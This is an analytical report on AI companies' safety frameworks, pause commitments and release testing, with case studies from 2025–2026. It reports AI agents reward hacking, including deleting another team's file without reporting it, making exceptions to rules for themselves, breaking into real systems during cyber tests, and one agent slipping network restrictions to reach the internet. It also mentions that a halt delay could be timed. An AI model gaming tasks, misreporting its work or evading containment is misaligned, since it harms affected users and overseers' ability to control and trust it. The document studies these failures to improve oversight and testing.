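Disclosure sometimes changes what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite a study that found British companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors after Britain required them to report those emissions. But those companies had to report one measurable quantity every year. When a company only describes the risk of discrimination in its annual report, readers have no figure to compare with the previous year's.

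### What the safety frameworks leave open

Safety frameworks are more detailed than annual reports, but they still leave companies a lot of discretion. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. They based the criteria on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one.

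The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A framework that combined the best of the twelve companies' answers on each criterion would score 54%, so companies could score much higher by copying one another.

These marks are harsh for a young industry, because SaferAI used practices that nuclear operators had decades to develop as its standard. Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't measure how safe it is relative to a nuclear power station. SaferAI also helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third, with 24%.

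All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. SaferAI wanted a measurable limit, such as a maximum number of deaths or amount of economic damage, but many companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without quantifying them. The median company scored zero on appointing an executive with specific responsibility for risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits. Without a measurable limit and a named person responsible for risk, a framework's commitments can't be tested.

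SaferAI also took off marks for phrases such as "may consider". A company whose framework says it "may consider" pausing development keeps its word whether or not it pauses. Companies have good reason to be cautious about firm promises, because the field changes quickly and they may not know which safeguard will work months later. But a company could promise to use a particular safeguard unless it publishes a reason for choosing another.

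SaferAI graded only the companies' frameworks, so a company could break every promise in its framework without lowering its score. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card. A draft of the framework included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. xAI left them out of the final version, published in August 2025, and Grok 4's results on cyber tests were above the draft's thresholds. xAI still scored 16%, close to the median and twice Cohere's score.

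Here the company's words and conduct plainly didn't match, and an outsider could see it because the promise and the draft thresholds were specific.

### The retreat from promises to pause

A developer that keeps a promise to pause may lose customers and investors to competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, reports that four companies have weakened their promises to pause. According to its reviewers, Anthropic had promised to pause by itself if it reached a danger threshold, but now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The reviewers also say that Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta has weakened its own, but they give fewer details about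 these two.

SaferAI's researchers also found that some commitments had weakened over time. They scored an older version of Anthropic's policy, so the score doesn't reflect the February 2026 revision. They point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat when a company doesn't publish a list of its changes with a reason for each.

If the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, a less careful one takes the lead, and the world may be no safer. This is a serious argument for making a pause depend on competitors, but every developer can make it. If two companies each promise to stop at a certain threshold only if the other stops, both can pass it without breaking their promises, because neither has stopped. One of the index's reviewers said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

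In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The institute objects that these offers would take effect only if several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, agreed to stop together on terms that everyone could verify. Nobody had specified what would start or end such a pause, or who would decide.

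The reviewers considered evidence up to 3 June 2026, before the worst of that year's break-ins by AI agents. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that by late September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. They also held back models from release that autumn. Both companies had earlier weakened their promises to pause, but they slowed down without waiting for an agreement that included China.

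This makes it hard to treat the weaker promises as proof of weaker conduct. The old promises might have made the companies slow down earlier, before the break-ins, but nobody knows. But the public clearly lost the ability to predict what these companies would do, and to say that they had broken a promise if they didn't do it.

### How far to trust the grades

The same index gives each company an overall grade. The institute collected public documents, news reports and benchmark results on 37 indicators in six areas, and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the areas they knew about, and could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas. The table shows each company's overall grade, its score out of 4.3, and its grades for three of the areas.

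| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D | F | C- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | D- |
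| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | F | F |

The reviewers' findings about specific tests are more useful than their grades. They found that no company had run a trial on its current flagship model to measure how much it helps people do something dangerous, although Anthropic had shown it could run one by doing so for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Almost no company had got a truly independent review of its own safety tests. Only OpenAI explained when outside testing happened relative to its own staff's use of new models, and it said that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

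The reviewers also compared some policies with what companies did. Meta's policy for protecting whistleblowers scored reasonably well, but the company was enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. The institute concluded that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on new laws.

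Part of the reviewers' criticism, that Anthropic had no independent audit, is already out of date. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its assessments of the company's risks.

The index's critics can fairly point to who runs it. As Axios reported, the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several reviewers, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, share its concerns. That probably lowers the grades across the board. No company got better than a D+ for existential safety, and a panel that thought human extinction through AI unlikely would surely have been more generous.

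The reviewers' views could also affect the ranking. One indicator is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and another is whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Mistral's leaders tend to play down such risks. If they sincerely think the danger is exaggerated, the company scores lower partly because its leaders disagree with the reviewers.

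The institute also counts answering its survey as one of the 37 indicators. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer, and they hold the bottom four places. Companies that neglect safety probably also ignore surveys about it, and these four probably got lower grades partly because the reviewers had less to read.

Mistral publishes the weights of its models so that customers can adapt them and add their own safety controls, and it told Axios that the index penalises this approach. It also argued that outsiders can scrutinise open models, whereas other developers decide "behind closed doors" what is safe. The complaint about the index is reasonable for some indicators. One of them measures whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the model. But Mistral also promised at the Seoul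 summit to publish a safety framework, which it could do while keeping its models open, and SaferAI lists Mistral among the companies that hadn't published one.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks rank highest in both the index and SaferAI's study, but the two rankings aren't independent. The institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and some of its evidence for the index's section on frameworks, although the institute's own reviewers chose the grades.

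### Do companies that talk more test less?

In the index, companies with high grades for information sharing, a rough measure of talk, also have high grades for risk assessment, a rough measure of testing. When the letter grades are converted to numbers, the correlation between the two is 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match and -1 is a perfect opposite. If talk displaced testing to any great extent, one might instead expect the companies that say the most about safety to test the least.

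This is weaker evidence against displacement than it looks, because most of it comes from the way the reviewers worked. They graded companies' testing largely from published documents, so a company that publishes nothing gets an F for testing no matter how much testing it does. "Information sharing" also covers disclosures such as the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, which are more useful to outsiders than a statement of values.

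The grades for current harms are a better measure because they include real incidents and benchmark tests run by outsiders. Their correlation with information sharing is lower, at 0.79, but still high. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud shared less than Meta but got better grades for current harms. A reviewer who admired a company's openness may still have graded its products more kindly, and large, rich companies can afford to produce more documents and run more tests.

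It would be better to compare what companies say with tests that they neither run nor report. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent might tamper with the program that scores its work instead of doing the work. The test covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios.

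*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Someone who asked only whether the agent had freed the space would have thought it had succeeded.

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Some of the other figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

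| Company | Overall index grade | Share of runs in which its agents cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5) |
| OpenAI | C | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Google DeepMind | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 18.6% (Gemini 4 Hydrogen), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | F | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Ranked by their best models in the table, the four companies come in nearly the same order as in the index, with only Anthropic and OpenAI trading places. A simple version of the displacement claim predicts the opposite. But two unrelated rankings of four companies would match at least this closely one time in six. If Google is ranked by its worst model instead, it drops below xAI, and unrelated rankings would match at least that closely three times in eight.

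The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI could also come from a single scenario, because an agent that cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%.

Google's figures are the most informative because two of its models differ by almost 55 percentage points, more than the gap between OpenAI's best model and xAI's Grok 4.7. Google has one set of AI principles, one safety framework and one grade in the index, so none of these can explain the difference by itself. Gemini 3.8 Flash is a generation older than the two Gemini 4 models, and Google may have trained it differently or learned how to reduce cheating since. A customer choosing between these products would learn very little from Google's grade of C.

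A low cheating rate doesn't show how much testing a company did, either. The company may have tested for cheating and fixed it, or its training may have reduced cheating for some other reason. Cotra warns that it's hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to do well on tests like this. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which makes it harder to train models to do well on them, but developers can still train models on similar ones.

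Results can also vary with the task. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to check each agent's actions for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. AISI treats its counts as minimums because the model could miss cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions but took them anyway, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. These were earlier models from the two companies that did best in Gray Swan's test.

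The small number of companies limits any comparison like this. With nine companies, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and with four it has to be stronger than 0.95. If talk led companies to run 10% fewer tests, differences in money, staff and products could easily hide that effect among nine companies. The comparison can count against the idea that the companies that talk most generally test least, but it can't rule out that each of them would have tested more if it had talked less.

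More companies wouldn't solve this without better information about testing. People outside Google can't tell from these results whether it tested Gemini 3.8 Flash for cheating before releasing it. Google may have tested the model, found the problem and released it anyway, or it may not have tested and so missed a fault that an outside startup found with 25 scenarios.

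## Whether failures in released products were foreseen and testable

Outsiders can't tell what Google knew about Gemini 3.8 Flash before releasing it. They know much more about a few other AI failures, because the company published an account of what went wrong, a reporter obtained internal documents, or a regulator stepped in. For four failures from 2025 and 2026, the record is complete enough to show what the company had said it valued, who had warned it, whether it had a relevant test, and what it did afterwards.

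Almost any fault looks predictable once it has happened, so it is fairer to count a fault as foreseen only if someone had described that kind of fault before the release, and as testable only if the company could have checked for it with methods available at the time. For example, someone who said in 2024 that training a chatbot on users' approval might teach it to flatter them foresaw a flattering chatbot, while someone who said only that chatbots might cause trouble did not.

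### OpenAI's flattering update

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged this behaviour, usually called sycophancy, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released anyway.

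OpenAI trains these models partly by scoring their answers and making the kinds of answer that score well more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked good separately, together weakened the main score that had been limiting sycophancy.

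Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. The small number of ordinary users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

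OpenAI also has expert testers who talk to each new model. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against good test results and happy users and decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. If people prefer a chatbot that flatters them, a trial of which version they prefer will favour the flattering one. The same bias had probably entered the training through thumbs-up clicks, so the trial was badly suited to catching its effects.

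OpenAI had therefore foreseen the general risk, and it could have tested for it, since it began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process straight after withdrawing the update. It is harder to say whether it should have listened to the testers. Suppose a company makes 200 updates and its testers feel uneasy about 40 of them. Four updates turn out to have a serious fault, and the testers had warned about three of those. Someone who investigates only the four failures may conclude that the company ignored reliable warnings, but 37 of the 40 warnings were false alarms. It might still be worth delaying 40 updates to stop three bad ones, especially if each delay lasts only a few days. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out fine.

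The testers knew the Model Spec well, so a written principle may have helped them sense that something was wrong, but it didn't give them a measurement to compare with the trial results.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It promised to treat sycophancy and similar faults as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. But its account includes no measurements of flattery in either version, so readers can't tell how much worse the update was, or how much flattery remained after OpenAI restored the previous version.

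### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

In August 2025 Reuters revealed "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a Meta document of more than 200 pages on what the company's chatbots could say. Global News carries the report as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rules let chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children but barred them from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

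Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the passages were mistakes and that company policy prohibited content that sexualises children. The rule book for the people building Meta's chatbots therefore contradicted the policy that the company cited to reporters. Researchers who scored promises to the White House had given Meta the point for protecting children.

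There were public warnings about Meta's chatbots before the Reuters report. The Wall Street Journal had reported that they flirted and engaged in sexual role play with teenagers, and Fast Company had reported that some of the sexually suggestive ones resembled children. After the Reuters report, Senator Edward Markey wrote to urge Meta "again" to keep minors away from its chatbots.

The rule book gave example replies marked acceptable or unacceptable, which is much of what a tester needs. Someone could have sent a chatbot a hundred messages written as a child and compared its answers with the examples. But the rules allowed flirting with a child, so a chatbot that did this would have passed. Until someone changed that rule, more testing would only have confirmed that the chatbot followed it.

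This rule came with worked examples, so somebody had thought about where to draw the line, though reviewers can miss things in a 200-page document. Evelyn Douek, who studies technology companies' regulation of speech at Stanford Law School, distinguished between letting a user post troubling material and producing it. After years of deciding which posts to delete, the company may have applied similar limits to its own chatbots out of habit. Or it may have worried that a stricter chatbot would be less popular. The Reuters report doesn't show which explanation, if either, is right.

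Meta removed the passages about flirting and romantic role play after Reuters asked about them. It didn't change other passages that Reuters had questioned, and it declined to provide the new version. The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta later changed its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers that were romantic or about self-harm. Stone had admitted that Meta enforced its policies inconsistently, so a new rule isn't enough to show that the chatbots behave differently. Outsiders could pose as teenagers and count the bad replies, but they would need a count from before the change to know how much it helped.

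The legal response began when Senator Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, told Meta to preserve its records and produce documents for Congress. The letter opened an inquiry but didn't establish that Meta had broken any law.

### Grok's images of real people

Around the new year of 2026, users got Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI on the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Most of the people were women, and some were children. Computer Weekly describes an AI Forensics study based on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of the images in the study, 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those showed people who appeared to be women.

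xAI had published a safety framework, but such frameworks mostly deal with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. X's first public response was about its users. PinkNews' *Ofcom makes ‘urgent contact’ with X over Grok generated child abuse material* (2026) quotes its warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That told users what they mustn't ask for, but not what Grok would refuse to make.

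Meta's leaked rule book is good evidence that xAI could have foreseen the problem. It had separate entries on requests for sexualised pictures of Taylor Swift. Meta's image generator was supposed to refuse to show her naked. If a user asked for her topless with her hands covering her breasts, it could show her holding an enormous fish instead. So at least one competitor had anticipated this kind of request in detail months earlier.

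A basic test would also have been simple. Testers could have uploaded photographs of adults who had agreed to take part, asked Grok to undress them, and counted how often it did. Tests involving children are harder because a successful test may create an illegal image, but a company could switch off the image generator and check only whether the system accepts the request.

It's less clear whether xAI ran any such test. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reports that Ofcom would examine whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service. If X hadn't, that would suggest it skipped a check. Even if X did update it, the assessment may have been poor, or good but not acted on.

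Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, quotes a statement that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes do something unexpected, followed by a promise to "fix the bug immediately". Given the AI Forensics figures, it is hard to believe that hacking explains the whole episode, because people were getting these pictures in large numbers by asking for them in public. The 53% may include pictures of users who wanted to see themselves in swimwear, so it isn't the share of images made without consent. The study also covered only a single week during the craze.

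By the morning after that statement, X had announced restrictions on altering pictures of real people. The restrictions reportedly applied to Grok's public posts but not to the Grok Assistant on the same site, and on 15 January people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make images of real people in swimwear. These quick checks showed that the restrictions had gaps, but measuring how much the restrictions reduced the problem would have required repeating the AI Forensics count with the same method. Ofcom welcomed the changes but kept investigating. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s xAI Faces Second UK Probe for Grok Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that Britain's data protection regulator opened its own investigation on 3 February.

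### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. These were not failures of released products. The models ran without some of the safeguards in customers' versions, as is normal when a developer wants to know the most a model can do.

Anthropic, Meta and Google had all used the same outside testing company, Irregular. In this kind of exercise, a model tries to retrieve information from a fictional company's computers. The test environment should have had no internet access, but a configuration error left it connected. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed an incident on 6 August. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed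 three incidents on 18 September. Those three had happened in May, and Irregular said that in late July it had told the developers concerned.

Anthropic has published the most detail. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models, Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. At first, Anthropic could reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August, it found another incident, from January, in records its first search had missed.

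All three developers say they value safety, and these tests were one way they acted on it. But the test setup also needed checking, and a tester can confirm before an exercise begins that nothing inside the environment can reach the internet. Anthropic accepts that careful checks of this kind, along with live monitoring, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Anthropic had partly foreseen how the models would behave and had described milder forms of the same recklessness in earlier system cards. But it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no permitted solution.

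Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives reason to doubt that simple indifference was to blame. In April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to tighten its security and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also froze changes to its model training environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of them. Anthropic says the security work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

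After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models. It then asked the companies that run these tests to verify isolation before each evaluation, make sure the task has a solution, tell the model which targets it may attack, and monitor the runs as they happen.

Anthropic also measured whether newer models behaved better. In a simulation based on one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. That is an improvement, but 30% is still far too high to rely on the models to avoid such actions. The newer models also acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave differently towards a real target.

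Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had appeared to think they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real, and that it had relied too heavily on their stated beliefs. A company's first account of a failure can therefore be too generous even when the company is trying to be open. OpenAI published its account of the flattering update only a week after the launch, so that account deserves the same caution.

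### Which explanation each case fits

These failures happened for different reasons, and only some of the reasons have much to do with talk of ethics.

| Case | Type of failure | Best evidence for displacement | Best evidence for incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI overruled a warning and had no launch test for flattery | Staff discussed the risk without adding a test | Users' approval outweighed testers' doubts |
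| Meta's chatbots | The written rule allowed the harm | The ethicist's approval may have reassured other reviewers | Meta changed the rule only after reporters asked about it |
| Grok | No relevant test has come to light | Very little | X added restrictions only after a public outcry |
| Cybersecurity tests | Developers and their contractor set up the tests badly | None, since the harm came from testing | Developers may have been in too much of a hurry to check |

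Meta's rules are the best candidate for displacement. If a lawyer had doubts about the passage but let it through because the chief ethicist had approved it, having an ethicist made the outcome worse. If the lawyer would have approved it anyway, the ethicist only failed to help. The reviewers' comments on earlier drafts might show which happened, and Congress could ask for them.

The GPT-4o update fits the incentives view better. Testers noticed something and spoke up, which would be surprising if talk about values had made them careless. OpenAI then gave more weight to figures showing that users liked the product. But it may have honestly misunderstood those figures, which would have led to the same launch. People had long discussed sycophancy, yet OpenAI had no launch test for it. This also fits displacement, if the discussion gave people the impression that someone was dealing with the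 problem. But the discussion may also be why OpenAI could start adding a test so soon afterwards.

The Grok case is evidence against the idea that only heavy talk about safety can explain a missing test. xAI got low grades for sharing information in the Future of Life Institute's index, and a company that says so little about safety is unlikely to have neglected testing because of talk. The incentives view explains this case better, but poor planning would explain it too.

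The break-ins don't fit either view well. The displacement claim predicts too little testing, but these developers were running thousands of tests. Pressure to move quickly may have played a part, since Anthropic admits that by the spring it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. But the break-ins happened in other environments, and checking for an internet connection takes little effort. Sabin, citing an unnamed source, reports that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. That sounds more like a misunderstanding between a client and a contractor, which can happen in any industry.

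More testing would therefore have had different effects in each case. It might well have prevented the problems with Grok and GPT-4o, if the tests had been the right ones and someone had acted on the results. Meta's chatbots would have passed tests based on Meta's own rules. More hacking exercises in the same faulty environment would probably have led to more break-ins.

### When OpenAI stopped training

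If we look only at failures, we miss cases where someone's concern stopped the work. One such case began on 20 September 2026, when an OpenAI agent in training got onto the live internet. The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service.

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. OpenAI had written a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to carry on. It relied on the assumptions that the agent could not reach the live internet and that OpenAI's monitoring would catch it if it did. The agent did reach the internet, so the first assumption was false. OpenAI stopped the run, and several days later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them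 with tools.

Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the end of the pause to 1 October. Training of its most advanced models now runs without live internet access, and the strongest models keep testing the barriers. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, a delay that an outsider with enough access could time.

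The safety case gave OpenAI something more definite to act on than the GPT-4o testers had. People can disagree about whether a model "felt" slightly off, but the agent had plainly reached the internet. This supports writing assumptions down, although doing so hadn't closed the gap and may have made staff overconfident. A few days into the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such training run. It also admitted that making these documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

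The circumstances were also very different from those of April 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and lawmakers were pressing the industry to slow down. That summer, OpenAI had already halted one kind of training for two weeks and indefinitely delayed its largest planned run of that kind, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On the day it announced the September pause, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. The incentives view can therefore explain the September pause as easily as it explains the releases that developers held back that autumn.

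A short pause in training is also easier to accept than withholding a finished product that customers like. The pause shows that safety concerns can stop expensive work at OpenAI, but not that they would have stopped the GPT-4o update.

### Why public failures don't give a failure rate

These four cases are in the public record because something went wrong and somebody found out. If a company tests for a fault, fixes it and launches a month late, there is usually no scandal and no reason to publish an account. So cases like these don't show that AI companies usually ignore warnings.

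Even a company's own figures can give a misleading failure rate. OpenAI says it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the flattering version was one of them and the other four were fine, one in five failed. With so few updates, that result is compatible with a long-run failure rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. The other four may also have had faults that nobody noticed, and the count leaves out minor updates.

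Anthropic's first review is unusual because it gives both the number of failures and the number of runs checked. It found six failures in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In the simulation, by contrast, the model was willing to do serious harm about 80% of the time. The rates differ so much partly because most of the 141,006 runs probably never gave a model both an open connection and a reason to use it. Neither the rate across this large collection of tests nor the rate for one model in one trap measures the chance that a released product will harm a customer.

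The number of known failures also depends on how hard people look for them. Anthropic found its first incidents when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search, and found another while gathering more records to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no further incident as serious. A company that never searched would have had fewer incidents to report and might have looked safer.

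To estimate the failure rate, a regulator could choose 100 launches at random from several companies' release records and obtain the files from before each one. Independent testers could check all 100 products for the same list of faults. The files would show whether staff had raised concerns before successful launches as well as failed ones. The regulator would also need files on products that a company delayed or cancelled, because a list of launches leaves out the cases where a warning worked.

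## How a principle becomes a release test, and how the test can mislead

One principle is that an AI assistant shouldn't endorse a harmful plan just to please its user. OpenAI's Model Spec already included much the same principle when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o, but OpenAI had no launch test for it. To turn the principle into a release gate, a rule that a product can't ship until it passes a stated test, a company has to decide what counts as a failure, how many trials to run, who makes the decision and what happens after release. A mistake in any of these can let a bad product pass.

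### Saying what counts as a failure

Suppose a man tells the assistant that he has stopped taking his epilepsy tablets because he feels well, and asks it to agree that this was brave. The assistant fails the test if it congratulates him, and passes if it tells him, however kindly, that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and urges him to ring his doctor today.

The company could define a failure as a case in which a user describes a plan with a serious and foreseeable risk of injury, financial ruin or harm to someone else, and the assistant either encourages the plan or leaves out the main danger. The company would still need examples of risks that count as serious and risks that don't. For instance, leaving a secure job to open a bakery is risky, but a woman who wants to do it is entitled to take that risk. The company also needs a second test made up of harmless plans, because an assistant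 that disapproved of everything would pass the first test and be useless. It might require the assistant to support at least 97% of those plans.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the thing it is named after. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used a test called Sycophancy, which measures how far a model repeats back the answer its user prefers. That is worth measuring, but a model could refuse to agree that seven eights are 54 and still congratulate the man with epilepsy. A company that used this test to decide whether to release a model would be checking a different behaviour from the one in the epilepsy case, though both are called sycophancy.

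The existing tests also cover some values much better than others. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures from 257 academic papers and sorted them under the 11 ethical principles that Jobin and colleagues had identified. About 90% fell under fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. Fairness alone had 367, while the seven least-measured principles, including dignity, sustainability and freedom, had 79 in total. The search ended in early 2024 and didn't cover companies' private tests. But a developer who looks in the literature will find many ways to measure whether a program treats two groups alike, and very few to measure whether an assistant respects a user's freedom to make her own mistakes.

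Only a quarter of the 791 measures covered interactions between a system and its user, which is where flattery occurs. Nearly all the trust measures did, but some of them rely on users' ratings of how much they trust the system. An assistant that flatters people might score very well on those ratings.

### Taking cases from real use

Staff who invent test cases tend to write blatant ones, such as a user who announces that he is about to drive home drunk. Real users may mention the danger in passing, or an hour into a conversation, or say that a friend who is a nurse thinks it's fine. The company should therefore base most of its cases on complaints and on real conversations with identifying details removed. The cases should cover health, money, work and relationships, in every language the company supports.

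Some of the users in the test should also argue back, because an assistant may object to a plan at first but give in the third time the user asks. If each trial ends after one reply, a pass shows only that the assistant doesn't give in immediately.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of dangerous abilities. In one British test of hacking ability, giving a model ten times as much text to work with improved its performance by up to 59%, and it was still improving at the largest amount tested. OpenAI recommends testing safeguards with the strongest attack the company claims they can withstand. For flattery, that would mean testing with a persistent and persuasive user rather than a single polite question.

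OpenAI also warns about broken test cases and contamination. A case is broken if, for example, its writer marked as harmful a plan that most doctors would approve. Contamination happens when test cases or close copies of them get into the training data, which can inflate the model's score. The company running the release test should keep its cases private, replace some of them each time, and never train on them.

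### Checking the graders

Suppose two people grade the same 1,000 replies and each marks 20 as failures, with only ten in common. They agree on 980 replies, or 98%, but that figure is misleading because nearly all of those replies were obviously fine. When one grader marks a failure, the other agrees only half the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and here it is only 0.49. Before running the full test, the company should look at the replies its graders disagree about and rewrite the definition until they agree on most of them. If they still can't agree whether praising a crash diet counts as encouragement, the problem is probably the definition.

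People can't easily grade hundreds of thousands of replies, so a developer will probably use a language model as the grader, as Guo and Wolfe did for the Model Spec. Somebody then has to measure how many failures the grader misses, for example by giving it 200 replies that people have agreed are failures. If it flags only 100 of them, each real failure in the main test has only an even chance of being recorded, and the highest failure rate compatible with a test that records no failures is twice what it would be with a perfect grader.

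People should read some of the passes too. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When reviewers read the model's successes, they found that some came from exploiting shortcuts. Leaving those out cut the estimate to about six hours.

### How many trials are enough?

If a model endorses a harmful plan in a proportion *p* of cases, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that fails once in 1,000 cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials cleanly. So after 3,000 clean trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%, because a model with a higher rate would have had less than about a 5% chance of that result. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean trials.

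| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day that this allows in 10 million similar conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
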